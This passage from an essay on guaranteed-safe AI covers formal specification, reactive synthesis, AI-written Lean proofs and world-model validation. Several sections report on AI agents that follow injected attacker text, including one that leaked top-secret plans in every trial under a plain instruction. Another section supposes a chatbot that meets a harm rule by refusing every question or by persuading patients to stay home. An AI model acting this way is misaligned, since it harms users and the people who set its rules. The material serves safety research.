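Undecidability rules out a procedure that works for all designs, but someone can still prove that a particular design is correct for every n, for instance by induction on the number of clients. Such a proof may take ingenuity to find, and finding proofs is another task at which AI improved greatly in 2026.

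### Proofs of theorems that everyone had agreed on

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of AI agents took 11 days in 2026 to write the first complete Lean proof of that theorem. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents later reproduced the result in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long. These agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

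The company Axiom Math went further with the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. In 34 places they had to depart significantly from the published arguments.

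These projects are strong evidence that AI can write very long formal proofs when it has a human proof to follow. Axiom's agents also had to get past errors in the published proof, so the work was more than translation. AI also doesn't always need a human proof. Anthropic contrasts its Fermat project with AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. The two steps that Tegmark and Omohundro considered hardest in 2023, generating code that meets a specification and proving that it does, have become much easier.

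Checking such proofs also takes considerable resources. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to check the Fermat proof, as he recounts in Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The checker must also be free of errors. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a bug, since patched, that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the same theorem.

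Mathematicians had agreed for decades on what the two mathematical projects needed to prove, an advantage that a safety proof would lack. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement of the theorem matched the one in Lean's standard mathematics library. But even a one-line statement can contain a mistake. Buzzard gives a version that looks right but is false because it lets the numbers be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

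The classification theorem can be stated briefly in words, but its Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them carefully. In the Xena post, he considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the Lean statement is right. This makes sense for a theorem that mathematicians already believe, because a mistake in the definitions would probably make the statement false and therefore unprovable.

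A successful proof is much weaker evidence that a safety specification is right. Suppose an engineer wants the battery in the power grid never to fall below one unit of charge, but mistakenly writes a rule that applies only while the gas plant is running. A controller that never starts the plant satisfies this rule. An AI could prove this in a few lines and Lean would accept the proof, but the battery would still run flat.

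## Why is the specification so hard to write?

The faulty battery rule is one line long, so an engineer would probably notice that it leaves out the hours when the gas plant is off. But specifications for real devices run to hundreds of lines. *Developing a Practical Reactive Synthesis Tool* (Ryzhyk and Walker, 2016) describes what it is like to write them. Ryzhyk and Walker spent several years building and using Termite, a tool that synthesizes device drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control hardware such as disks and webcams.

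### Eight device drivers and a jukebox

A Termite specification resembles a C test program. Most of it models the driver's environment (the device and the operating system), including all the events they can produce. The rest lists the functions the driver must provide, with empty bodies, and the goals the driver must reach infinitely often. Termite turns the specification into a GR(1) game, solves the game and fills in the empty functions.

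| Driver | Lines of specification | Lines of driver code | Seconds to solve the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB webcam | 487 | 113 | 215 |
| PC serial port | 289 | 74 | 210 |
| Samsung serial port | 380 | 37 | 645 |
| STM SPI bus | 317 | 24 | 67 |
| Samsung SPI bus | 327 | 40 | 25 |
| Samsung I2C bus | 326 | 79 | 45 |
| Real-time clock | 370 | 84 | 56 |
| IDE disk | 668 | 94 | 285 |

Even the slowest game took under 11 minutes, so computation was not the main problem for these simple devices. But every specification was 4 to 13 times as long as its driver. Ryzhyk and Walker were not surprised, because engineers usually design devices to be easy to control. Synthesis saves the most writing on problems like checkers, which has short rules but a very complicated winning strategy. Many tasks people want to give AI systems also have complicated solutions, but nobody has short formal statements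 of those tasks.

One of the project's four lessons is that synthesis makes developers more productive only if they can reuse specifications. For example, developers can use one model of the operating system for all network drivers, and hardware designers often already have a model of the device.

Ryzhyk and Walker explain Termite with the example of a jukebox. A drum holds up to 256 records, a mechanical arm moves one of them to the turntable, and customers choose records on a number pad. The controller must repeatedly reach a state in which no selection is waiting, which it can do only by playing every record customers select. Termite's original controller did so, but it left the last record on the turntable, so the next customer had to wait longer while the arm put it back.

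The controller met its specification, which was missing a requirement. Ryzhyk and Walker could have added the requirement, but they found such additions awkward and error-prone. It was easier to insert one command into the generated code. They had tried fully automatic generation for several years, and it "consistently failed to produce satisfactory implementations".

They therefore changed Termite so that developers could edit the code while the tool was generating it. Termite checks that each edit still leaves the controller in a winning position, then generates the rest of the code to fit. For the eight drivers, it generated 60% to 90% of the code. Developers wrote the remainder, partly to make the code faster or tidier, and partly because Termite had assumed that the driver could read the device's internal state. Termite's creators concluded that a practical tool has to combine automation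 with human input.

A specification can fail in four ways. It may be unrealizable, meaning that no controller can meet it. It may leave out something the engineer cares about, as with the jukebox. It may allow a controller to meet it vacuously, without doing the job. Or the formula may mean something other than what the engineer had in mind. Only unrealizability stops the tool. In the other three cases, the engineer receives a controller and a valid proof that it meets the specification.

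### When no controller exists

Suppose someone writing the jukebox model leaves out the line that starts the arm after the command to put a record on the turntable. The simulated arm then never moves, no record plays, and Termite reports that the specification is unrealizable. Termite also computes the environment's winning strategy, but such a strategy can have too many branches for anyone to read.

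Termite's debugger turns the strategy into a game in which the debugger plays the environment and the user plays the controller. The debugger selects a record that is already in position, and the user types the command to put it on the turntable. The user expects a signal that the arm has finished, but it never comes. They step through the model line by line and find that one is missing. A typical session took a few minutes. Before they had the debugger, Ryzhyk and Walker had to reread the specification until they found the mistake, and they could not predict how long that would take.

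The user can only notice that something is wrong if they know what a correct controller would do. In the worst case, they write the whole controller by hand before they find the mistake in the specification. Ryzhyk and Walker concluded that synthesizing a driver takes similar knowledge and skill to programming one. They also advise building up a specification in small steps, starting, for example, with the device's initialization. If a new step makes the specification unrealizable, the user has little to search through to find the mistake.

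Another approach is to look for an unrealizable core. This is a set of guarantees that no controller can meet together, although one could if the engineer dropped any one of them. Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, use a lift with three floors as an example. The lift must:

- start on the first floor;
- move at most one floor at a time;
- not move up unless somebody has pressed a button;
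- eventually answer every request;
- visit every floor infinitely often.

These requirements sound reasonable, but if nobody ever presses a button, the lift can never leave the first floor. One core consists of the starting floor, the ban on moving up without a request, and the repeated visits to the second floor. The ban is in all six of the specification's cores, so an engineer who wants to change only one guarantee has to change the ban. They could also keep the ban and drop the visits to the second and third floors. The algorithm can't make this choice, because it depends on whether the building's owner wants an idle lift to wait or to keep making rounds.

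Most of the specifications that Maoz and Shalom tested had more than one core, so an engineer who resolves one conflict may still have others to resolve. Finding a core also requires checking realizability many times, though their algorithms are faster than earlier ones.

Some tools also propose repairs. The survey *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) reports that most of them add assumptions that rule out the environment's winning moves. For the lift, assuming that people press buttons infinitely often would make the specification realizable, but the assumption fails if the building closes for good.

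### When the specification leaves something out

An incomplete specification is harder to detect because the tool finishes normally. Kress-Gazit and Torfah point out that nobody can define completeness formally, since it depends on what the designer intended. For example, the arbiter's three original rules don't determine which client goes first if both request the bus at once. A tool might always favour client 1, and the engineer may not find out until client 2's users complain.

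One aid is a skeleton, a version of the controller that marks every output as on, off or open, where "open" means that the specification allows either value. For an arbiter that favours client 1, the skeleton marks that preference as open. It also marks the grants in the first step as open, which is probably unimportant. The engineer still has to decide which open choices are important, and a large controller may have a great many.

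Balachander, Filiot and Raskin (2023), in *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints*, let the engineer add examples instead of formulas. They gave the arbiter's three rules to three synthesis tools, and all three returned the controller that alternates grants regardless of the requests. The website for Strix, one of the tools, suggests extra formulas that forbid unrequested grants. With these, Strix produced a nine-state controller, which was more complicated than necessary.

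Two short examples worked better. In one, nobody requests the bus and nobody gets it, then client 1 requests and gets it, and then client 2 does the same. In the other, both request at once, client 1 gets the bus, and client 2 gets it in the next step. The algorithm generalized from these to a small controller that waits for requests and still guarantees the three rules for all inputs. Examples are easier to write than formulas because the engineer chooses the inputs as well as the outputs, and doesn't have to think about everything the environment might do.

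Examples cover only the cases their writer has thought of. Someone who has not thought about the jukebox's next customer will not write an example in which the arm puts the record away. Examples also do not make the computation easier in the worst case, which is still doubly exponential.

### When a controller meets the specification vacuously

Suppose a lift must eventually come to the second floor whenever its doors are closed and somebody there has pressed the button:

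- G ((closed ∧ b2) → F at2)

A controller can satisfy this rule by never closing the doors, but then the lift never moves. A vacuity check can find the problem by testing whether the controller also satisfies a stronger rule. Here, it can replace "F at2" with "false", so that the rule requires the doors never to be closed while someone is waiting on the second floor. The controller satisfies that rule too, so the part about coming to the second floor had no effect.

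Such a warning doesn't always point to a mistake. A rule might require a reactor's controller to shut the reactor down if it overheats. The best controller never lets the reactor overheat, so it also satisfies the rule vacuously. Many safety rules describe what to do in situations that should never occur, so a person has to decide which warnings matter.

A controller can also escape its obligations by making an environment assumption false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that synthesis tools often produce such controllers. The paper's algorithm accepts only controllers that always leave the environment able to meet its liveness assumptions. It needs four nested loops instead of GR(1)'s three, but its worst-case running time grows at the same rate.

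Experts overlook vacuous solutions too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a function that returns the common elements of two lists. GPT-4 wrote a specification that required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repetitions. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification should also have required every common element to appear in the result.

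An automated test caught the mistake. The test takes a correct example, such as the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] with the result [2, 3], and checks that the specification accepts it. It then changes the result, for instance to the empty list, and checks that the specification rejects it. A specification that accepts the wrong result is too weak. The test needs correct examples, so somebody must already know what the function should do in at least a few cases.

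### When the formula means something else

Consider the sentence "If there is ever smoke, the alarm must always ring." Two translations are:

- F smoke → G alarm
- G (smoke → G alarm)

The second formula requires the alarm to ring from the moment the detector senses smoke. The first requires it to ring from the first step if there is ever smoke, even years later. A controller's output can't depend on future input, so the only way to satisfy the first formula is to ring the alarm all the time. The formula is realizable, so a synthesis tool would return this alarm without reporting an error.

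In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people make such mistakes, using sentences much like this one. Over two years, they surveyed students in a logic course and 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before, most of whom worked at least partly in formal methods. Participants translated in both directions between English and LTL, and judged whether particular runs satisfied a formula. They made mistakes in all three tasks, but most often when translating English into LTL, which is what anyone writing a specification has to do. The researchers made errors similar to the students'.

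The study began after two of its researchers attended a talk on using LTL to plan a robot's movements. The speaker made a mistake when introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of the logic, noticed it.

No algorithm can find this kind of error from the formula alone, because the error is a mismatch between the formula and what somebody wanted. Lahiri writes that specifications have no "oracle" except the user, so a good tool should make the most of every question it asks. TiCoder does this for ordinary programs. If a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list, [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could become [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for an input on which they differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that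 they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder.

With the same approach, a tool could show the user a run in which the alarm stays silent until there is smoke, and ask whether this is acceptable. But the tool would first have to generate both formulas. The evidence so far also comes from small, self-contained functions. Lahiri lists programs with side effects and concurrency among the open problems, and reactive systems usually have both.

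### How accurately can AI translate a specification?

Autoformalization would let engineers avoid writing formulas. In *Natural Synthesis*, Schmitt and colleagues tested it on the 57 general specifications from the SYNTCOMP collection, each at its largest size. They wrote an English description of each specification, and Gemini 3.1 Pro translated it back into the competition's format. The model had three attempts to produce valid syntax and received error messages between attempts. Another program then tried to prove that the translation was logically equivalent to the original.

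On average over three runs, about 9 translations were equivalent to the original, 9 were different, 13 were malformed, and 26 were still undecided after 30 minutes. Half of the 18 that the program could decide were therefore right. That proportion may not hold for the undecided ones, which are probably larger or more complicated.

A translation that differs from the original may still be correct, since an English description can have several reasonable readings. But the test was easier than an engineer's task in one way, because the researchers wrote their descriptions from finished formal specifications, where the details had already been worked out. An engineer's first description is likely to leave more details undecided.

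The model then wrote a circuit for each translation. About 34 of the 57 circuits provably satisfied the machine-written specification, but only about 26 of these were shown to satisfy the original as well. The other eight could accurately be labeled "verified" because they satisfy the machine-written formula, but the label would give no assurance that they match the English description. Schmitt and colleagues could tell the two groups apart because they had the original specifications. An engineer who starts from an English description has no original to compare the formula with, and would see all 34 circuits as verified.

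Some of the eight circuits, a quarter of those verified, may be correct, because checking a circuit against the original can time out. The published figures don't separate timeouts from real violations. Repairing the syntax may also have contributed to the gap. The model wrote its circuits from the first draft of each translation, but the checker required valid syntax, and the model sometimes changed the meaning while fixing the syntax. About four circuits satisfied the original but were not shown to satisfy the translation.

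Correct syntax is poor evidence of correct meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes a system that helps small language models write LTL by restricting them to its grammar and showing them relevant examples. With this help, the share of syntactically valid formulas from one such model, Mistral-7B, rose from 10% to 93%, but only 38.5% of its formulas had the right meaning. Larger models do better, but their mistakes are harder to notice if the formula looks right.

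When Gemini wrote circuits directly from the English descriptions, about 32 satisfied the original, compared with 30 when it first translated the descriptions into a formal specification. Translating first therefore didn't help the model find correct circuits. Schmitt and colleagues still recommend producing a formal specification so that engineers can inspect and correct it. This is sensible, but the engineers would have to read LTL accurately, and Greenman and colleagues found that even researchers sometimes misread it.

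### Turning an agent's instructions into rules

Developers of AI agents have a similar problem. They can give an agent written instructions about what it must not do, but a language model can fail to follow them or follow an attacker's text instead. Several groups therefore translate the instructions into formal rules. A separate program enforces these rules by checking each action before the agent takes it.

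In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) worked with a policy of 88 rules for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had programmed 23 of these rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues had a language model translate the policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. Conventional software checked the result for syntax errors, contradictions and vacuous rules, and another language model judged whether the rules meant the same as the original text.

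They then replayed recorded runs of agents and counted how many the new rules would have blocked. Among runs in which the agent tried to write data, the rules would have blocked between 94% and 100%, depending on the setup. This result is hard to interpret because the runs include ordinary tasks as well as attacks, and a rule against all writing would score 100%. Many of the blocks may be justified. The two rules that applied most often require the agent to restate which patient it is dealing with and to get confirmation before writing. But Mondl and colleagues measured only how much the rules covered, not whether an agent could still do its job under them. They warn that developers faced with overly strict rules may switch the protection off.

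According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a real check of meaning would have to show that the text and the formal policy agree on every decision in every state the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly because the text is ambiguous. Most existing systems rely on a language model's translation without validating it.

### Is a safety specification small enough to get right?

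Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can reply that much of this difficulty comes from requiring a specification to describe the whole job. A safety specification only has to rule out what must never happen, while training produces the rest of the desired behavior. Leaving a record on the turntable annoys customers but harms nobody, so a safety specification could ignore it. Khalimov considers writing complete specifications the main obstacle to synthesis, but notes that it is less of a problem in model checking, which requires only the properties you want to check.

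*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this reply. It protects agents with a rule that blocks a message if the recipient is outside the organization, untrusted text has influenced the message, and the message carries sensitive data. The rule has only these three conditions and doesn't describe the agent's job. In a small test of five trials, no attack succeeded under the rule, and the agent completed its ordinary task every time. With only an instruction not to leak data, the agent sent top-secret plans to the attacker in all five trials. A separate test used AgentDojo, a collection of attacks on agents, with a policy that likewise tracks what has influenced each action. The policy reduced the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to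 62.5%.

However, the three-condition rule is short because other parts of the system define its terms. The software has to track which texts influenced a message, and somebody has to label the sensitive files. If a label is missing, the rule lets the file through. The jukebox's four safety rules, such as not turning the drum while the arm is down, are also only one line each. But they are part of a specification of about 80 lines, most of which describes how the jukebox works and so gives terms like "arm down" their meaning.

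"Cause no serious harm" looks even shorter. In LTL it is G ¬harm, and all the difficulty is in defining harm. *VIGIL* (2026), another system that enforces rules on agents, instructs its translator to answer "Unsupported" if it can't express a rule using the actions and data it has been given. For most agents, that would be the right answer for this rule, because their data doesn't record whether anyone was harmed.

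Suppose somebody has to define harm for a chatbot that gives medical advice. If harm means any serious decline in a user's health, the specification is unrealizable, because some users will get worse whatever the chatbot does. If only declines caused by its advice count, a chatbot that refuses every question meets the specification, even when a user describes a heart attack. If refusing can also count as harm, the definition has to state which users the chatbot must help and how. The developer might measure harm by hospital admissions instead, but the chatbot could then meet the specification by persuading sick people to stay at home.

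Dalrymple's rule for AI controllers compares the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, so it does not attribute every illness to the chatbot. But it requires a world model that can predict both outcomes for each patient. Another option is to train a neural network to classify outcomes as harmful or not, and use its output in the formula. The proof would then establish that the network never classifies an outcome as harmful in the modelled world, which is reassuring only if its classifications are correct in the cases that the chatbot brings about.

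Narrower rules avoid these problems. The medical-records policy requires the agent to check for allergies before it orders medication, and a program can enforce this because it can see both steps. But the policy for this one kind of agent took 88 rules, and an agent could follow all of them and still order the wrong drug.

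## What is a guarantee worth when the environment breaks its assumptions?

The rule that an agent must check for allergies before it orders medication protects patients only if their allergy records are correct. Neither the agent nor the program that enforces the rule can ensure this, so whoever writes the rule has to assume it.

Almost every useful specification needs assumptions like this, because a controller chooses only its own outputs and an unrestricted environment can prevent most things people want. The arbiter's clients can keep the bus forever, demand can drain the battery, and nobody may ever call the lift. Without assumptions, a controller can usually guarantee little more than facts about its own outputs, such as that it never grants the bus to two clients at once.

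Engineers therefore ask for a controller that satisfies the formula "assumptions → guarantees". An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so if an assumption fails, any behaviour satisfies the specification. The proof of correctness then gives the engineer no information about what the controller will do.

### A robot in a doorway

Suppose a robot patrols between a corridor and a room, with one door between them. In each step, the environment decides whether the door is open, and the robot then chooses to be in the corridor, in the doorway or in the room. It can enter or leave the room only in a step in which the door is open. The door starts closed and the robot starts outside. The robot must keep visiting both places:

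- GF room ∧ GF corridor

This is unrealizable, since the door might never open. The engineer adds two assumptions. The door opens infinitely often, and it can't swing open while the robot stands in the doorway:

- GF open
- G ((doorway ∧ ¬open) → X ¬open)

The intended controller waits in the corridor until the door opens, enters the room, waits there until the door opens again, and returns. It never stands in the doorway, so the door is always free to open.

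Another controller steps into the doorway at once and stays there forever. The door is closed in the first step, so the assumption about blocking implies that it stays closed in every later step, which contradicts GF open. If the door opens anyway, the assumption about blocking is false. At least one assumption is therefore always false, so the implication is always true even though the robot never visits the room.

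Nothing makes a synthesis tool favor the intended controller. Bounded synthesis tries the smallest controllers first, so it would return the blocking controller, which needs one state, rather than the intended one, which needs two. The inner loop of the GR(1) algorithm also searches for positions like the doorway, where the controller can wait while an assumption stays false.

Majumdar and colleagues got a similar result from a real tool, slugs. Two robots share a small maze and must pass through the same narrow middle section to reach their goals. The controller runs one robot, and the specification assumes that the other reaches both of its goals infinitely often. Under the controller that slugs produced, the first robot waits for the other to pass, moves onto one of the other's goals and never leaves. If the other robot doesn't set off at once, the first parks in the middle section forever.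 Maoz and Ringert, in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, examined 79 specifications and found that they commonly let the system force the environment to violate its assumptions.

An assumption can also fail without the controller causing it. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. When too many arrive, a controller that merely satisfies the implication may stop serving planes altogether. A sensible one would ignore the extra planes or respond a little more slowly.

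One proposal sets four goals for a controller. It should be correct when the assumptions hold, do as well as it can when they fail, keep trying when success isn't certain, and help the environment meet the assumptions. Ordinary synthesis pursues only the first goal. The table shows how three approaches would score the possible outcomes. The numbers only rank outcomes within a column.

| Assumptions | Guarantees | Plain implication | Resilience to errors | Cooperation |
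|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fail | Hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Hold | Fail | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fail | Fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot in the doorway belongs in the bottom row. It gets full marks under the plain implication and the lowest mark under cooperation.

### Looking for weaker assumptions

An engineer can repair the doorway specification by replacing GF open with a weaker assumption:

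- GF (open ∨ doorway)

The new assumption requires the door to keep opening unless the robot keeps standing in the way. If the robot stands in the doorway forever and the door stays closed, both assumptions are now true, so the robot has to meet its guarantees and fails to. The intended controller still works because it never enters the doorway. The new assumption is also more likely to be true of a real door because it requires less.

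*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) presents an algorithm that takes an unrealizable specification and computes an assumption that makes it realizable. The environment must be able to meet this assumption whatever the system does. The original pair of doorway assumptions fails this test because the robot can block the door, while the repaired pair passes.

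They also wanted the assumption to be as weak as possible, which turned out to be hard even to define. One of their examples comes from a hardware design. Every request must eventually receive a grant, but a grant may not directly follow a cancel signal or another grant. An environment that cancels in every step makes this unrealizable. Several assumptions would help:

- G ¬cancel rules out cancelling altogether, so the controller can ignore the cancel signal.
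- GF ¬cancel requires pauses in the cancelling even if nobody has made a request.
- G (request → X F (¬cancel ∨ grant)) requires a pause only while a request is unanswered.

Infinitely many other assumptions would also work, and sometimes no weakest one exists. Suppose a robot must choose between a front door and a back door, then wait there until it opens. Assuming that the front door eventually opens is enough, and so is assuming that the back door does. The weaker assumption that at least one door opens is not enough, because the robot doesn't know which to choose.

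Chatterjee and colleagues therefore treat safety and liveness assumptions separately. For safety, their algorithm forbids environment moves after which the specification could not be met even with full cooperation. The smallest set of such moves is unique, and the algorithm finds it in time polynomial in the size of the game. For liveness, it lists moves that the environment must make infinitely often if it has the chance infinitely often. Finding the shortest list is NP-hard, so the algorithm instead finds one that would no longer be sufficient if any single move were removed. Brenguier (2016), in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, later identified the weakest assumptions that ensure a controller exists, and gave an algorithm for those that the environment can ensure.

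The result can be hard to interpret. For the hardware example, the algorithm returned an automaton that Chatterjee and colleagues could not express as an LTL formula. An engineer would have to decide whether this automaton describes the real environment. The algorithm can't help with that because it works from the specification alone, calculating only what the controller needs from the environment.

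### Controllers that leave the environment room

The engineer can also leave the assumptions unchanged and use the algorithm by Majumdar and colleagues, which rejects controllers that permanently block their environment. The algorithm allows a robot to stand in the doorway for an hour, because the door can open after it leaves, but not to stay there forever.

Engineers can't add this requirement as another LTL formula, because it concerns what could still happen after each step, not just what does. Some specifications that a controller could meet only by blocking its environment also become unrealizable, though engineers would probably want to know about these anyway. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert) describes a similar method for controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying any of its assumptions.

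This remedy works only against failures that the controller causes. If the door's motor burns out, GF open is false and the specification allows the robot to do anything, including parking in front of the fire exit.

### Degrading gracefully

Other methods deal with assumptions that fail on their own. Bloem and colleagues describe a version of GR(1) synthesis that tolerates up to k violations of the safety assumptions at a time, if the system then has enough time to recover. Another method looks for a controller that keeps the number of steps that violate a guarantee in proportion to the number that violate an assumption. With such a controller, one extra plane might delay a few others but not all of them.

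Counting violations doesn't work for liveness assumptions such as GF open, because they don't fail at any particular moment. An engineer can replace GF open with a deadline, such as "the door opens at least once every ten minutes". The controller can then detect a violation, but the deadline is a stronger assumption and more likely to fail.

When no controller can guarantee success, designers can still look for a best-effort controller, which is one that no other controller beats by succeeding in all the same situations and at least one more. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin proved that finding such a controller under LTL assumptions is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same complexity as ordinary LTL synthesis. A controller can also hand over to a person. In one method that Bloem and colleagues discuss, the controller checks whether the environment is following a strategy that would defeat it, and alerts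 a human operator at least a set number of steps before a failure could occur.

The main drawback is that somebody must also specify how bad each violation is, which planes may wait and how much warning an operator needs. Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches in 2014 and found none that met all four of their goals.

### Good-enough synthesis

In *Good-Enough Synthesis*, Almagor and Kupferman (2020) do without explicit assumptions. They call an input sequence hopeful if at least one output sequence, paired with it, satisfies the specification. The controller has to satisfy the specification on every hopeful input sequence, and nothing is required of it on the others.

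For the patrolling robot, the hopeful sequences are those in which the door opens infinitely often. The engineer only needs to write GF room ∧ GF corridor and the rule about entering and leaving. The definition covers every possible sequence of door movements, including those that a robot standing in the doorway would have prevented. A robot that stands there forever therefore fails on every hopeful sequence, while the intended controller succeeds on all of them.

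Good-enough synthesis is also 2EXPTIME-complete, so it isn't harder than ordinary synthesis in the worst case. But Almagor and Kupferman point out that nobody knows whether the system has met its specification. They suggest adding a monitor that raises a green flag once success is certain and a red flag once it is impossible. The flags help with some specifications, but neither is ever raised for the patrol, because whatever the door has done so far, it may still open regularly from then on or never open again.

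The problem is more serious for safety rules. Suppose the battery in the power grid faces a two-unit shortfall every hour. No controller can then maintain the minimum charge, so the inputs are not hopeful. The controller is excused and may switch off the gas plant, although people would want it to keep running. To address this, Almagor and Kupferman let the engineer divide a specification into a strong part, which must hold in every environment, and a weak part, which must hold only for hopeful inputs. But the minimum charge can't go into the strong part because no controller can guarantee it.

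Another version gives each run a score between 0 and 1 and requires the controller to achieve the best score possible for the inputs it receives. With a suitable score, the controller would have to limit a blackout it couldn't prevent. As with graceful degradation, somebody has to define the score.

### Bugs in software with a proof

Some of the best evidence on how often assumptions fail in practice comes from *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). A distributed system runs on several computers, which have to coordinate even when some crash or messages go missing. The team studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three such systems with machine-checked proofs. The systems ranged from 20,000 to 54,000 lines of code, including the proofs.

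For more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation, looked for assumptions that might be wrong, and wrote tests for them. One of their tools simulated awkward but permitted behaviour by the operating system, such as delivering a network packet twice or interrupting a write to disk. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They reported the bugs to the developers, who fixed or confirmed nearly all of them.

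| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the operating system | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a client program could never fail because it repeated a condition that the program had just tested |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success for every program, including obviously wrong ones, if the prover had crashed |
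| Protocols for coordinating the computers | 0 | |

The proofs covered the protocols, which are the hardest part to get right. Fonseca and colleagues specifically searched the protocols for bugs. They also examined a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use and found 12 protocol bugs among 555 reports. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were much larger and had many more features. Three research prototypes are also a small sample, but the proofs seem to have worked for the parts they covered.

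Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the environment. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but Chapar sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A single lost message could permanently hide later updates from some users. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code crashed when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not cover the function's memory use.

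One of the specification bugs was disputed. IronFleet's code recognized repeated requests and executed each only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the relevant correctness property differently.

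These results are partly encouraging for provably safe AI. The bugs were mostly in places that people can identify in advance, usually a few hundred lines of code. By testing only those places, the team's toolkit could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no bugs in its connecting code. But the environment here was networks, disks and operating systems, which engineers built and documented. A proof about medical advice would need assumptions about human bodies and behaviour, which are much harder to list and test.

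### How to validate a world model

In proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, the world model contains most of the assumptions about the environment. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a model that predicts well may still be inadequate for a safety proof. Current models are good at learning which events tend to occur together, but they usually don't represent the limits within which their predictions are valid, or what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. For example, a model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer certifying a self-driving car also needs to know how the risk changes when visibility gets worse during a journey or a sensor becomes less reliable.

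Validating a world model by observation alone takes an enormous amount of data. By the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, a power grid meets the nuclear safety standard only if its world model is wrong in at most about one hour in 88 million. To establish this with 95% confidence, engineers would have to observe about 264 million hours, or roughly 30,000 years, without an error. A thousand similar grids would provide the data in 30 years, but only if conditions stayed the same throughout. Dalrymple and colleagues' objection to relying on safety tests therefore also applies to a world model checked only against data.

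Engineers can do better by treating the parts of a model differently. A battery's charge changes by what flows in and out, which is ordinary physics and needs no 30,000-year test. No such law governs demand and weather, so the model should allow a range of possibilities for them.

The world model provides this range by returning a set of probability distributions, also called an uncertainty set. A wider set is more likely to include the true distribution but gives a weaker guarantee. In the battery example, assuming the gas plant runs throughout, a full battery falls below its minimum within four hours only if all four hours bring a two-unit shortfall.

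| What the model allows | Highest chance of failure within four hours |
|---|---|
| A 1% chance each hour, independently | 1 in 100 million |
| Up to 5% each hour, independently | 1 in 160,000 |
| Up to 5% in the first hour, and up to 90% after each such shortfall | 1 in 27 |
| Any sequence of shortfalls | Certain failure |

The last row is the ordinary synthesis game, in which the specification is unrealizable. Choosing an uncertainty set is therefore much like choosing an environment assumption. If the set is too narrow, the guarantee may not apply to the real grid, and if it is too wide, there is no useful guarantee.

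Data can help narrow the set. Delgrange describes a family of methods that keep every world model that is consistent with the data so far, and accept a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. But these methods need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments. More recent work has proved similar results for large neural networks, but Delgrange notes that it doesn't yet offer practical algorithms in which the agent uses its world model to choose actions.

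Checks during operation can detect some of the remaining errors. If the model allows a shortfall of at most two units and a meter records three, the operators know that the guarantee no longer applies. Wrong probabilities take longer to notice, because one unlikely event doesn't refute them. Delgrange proposes estimating the model's error separately for each situation and letting the agent plan only as far ahead as the model is reliable. This might limit a warehouse robot to short plans in an unfamiliar aisle.

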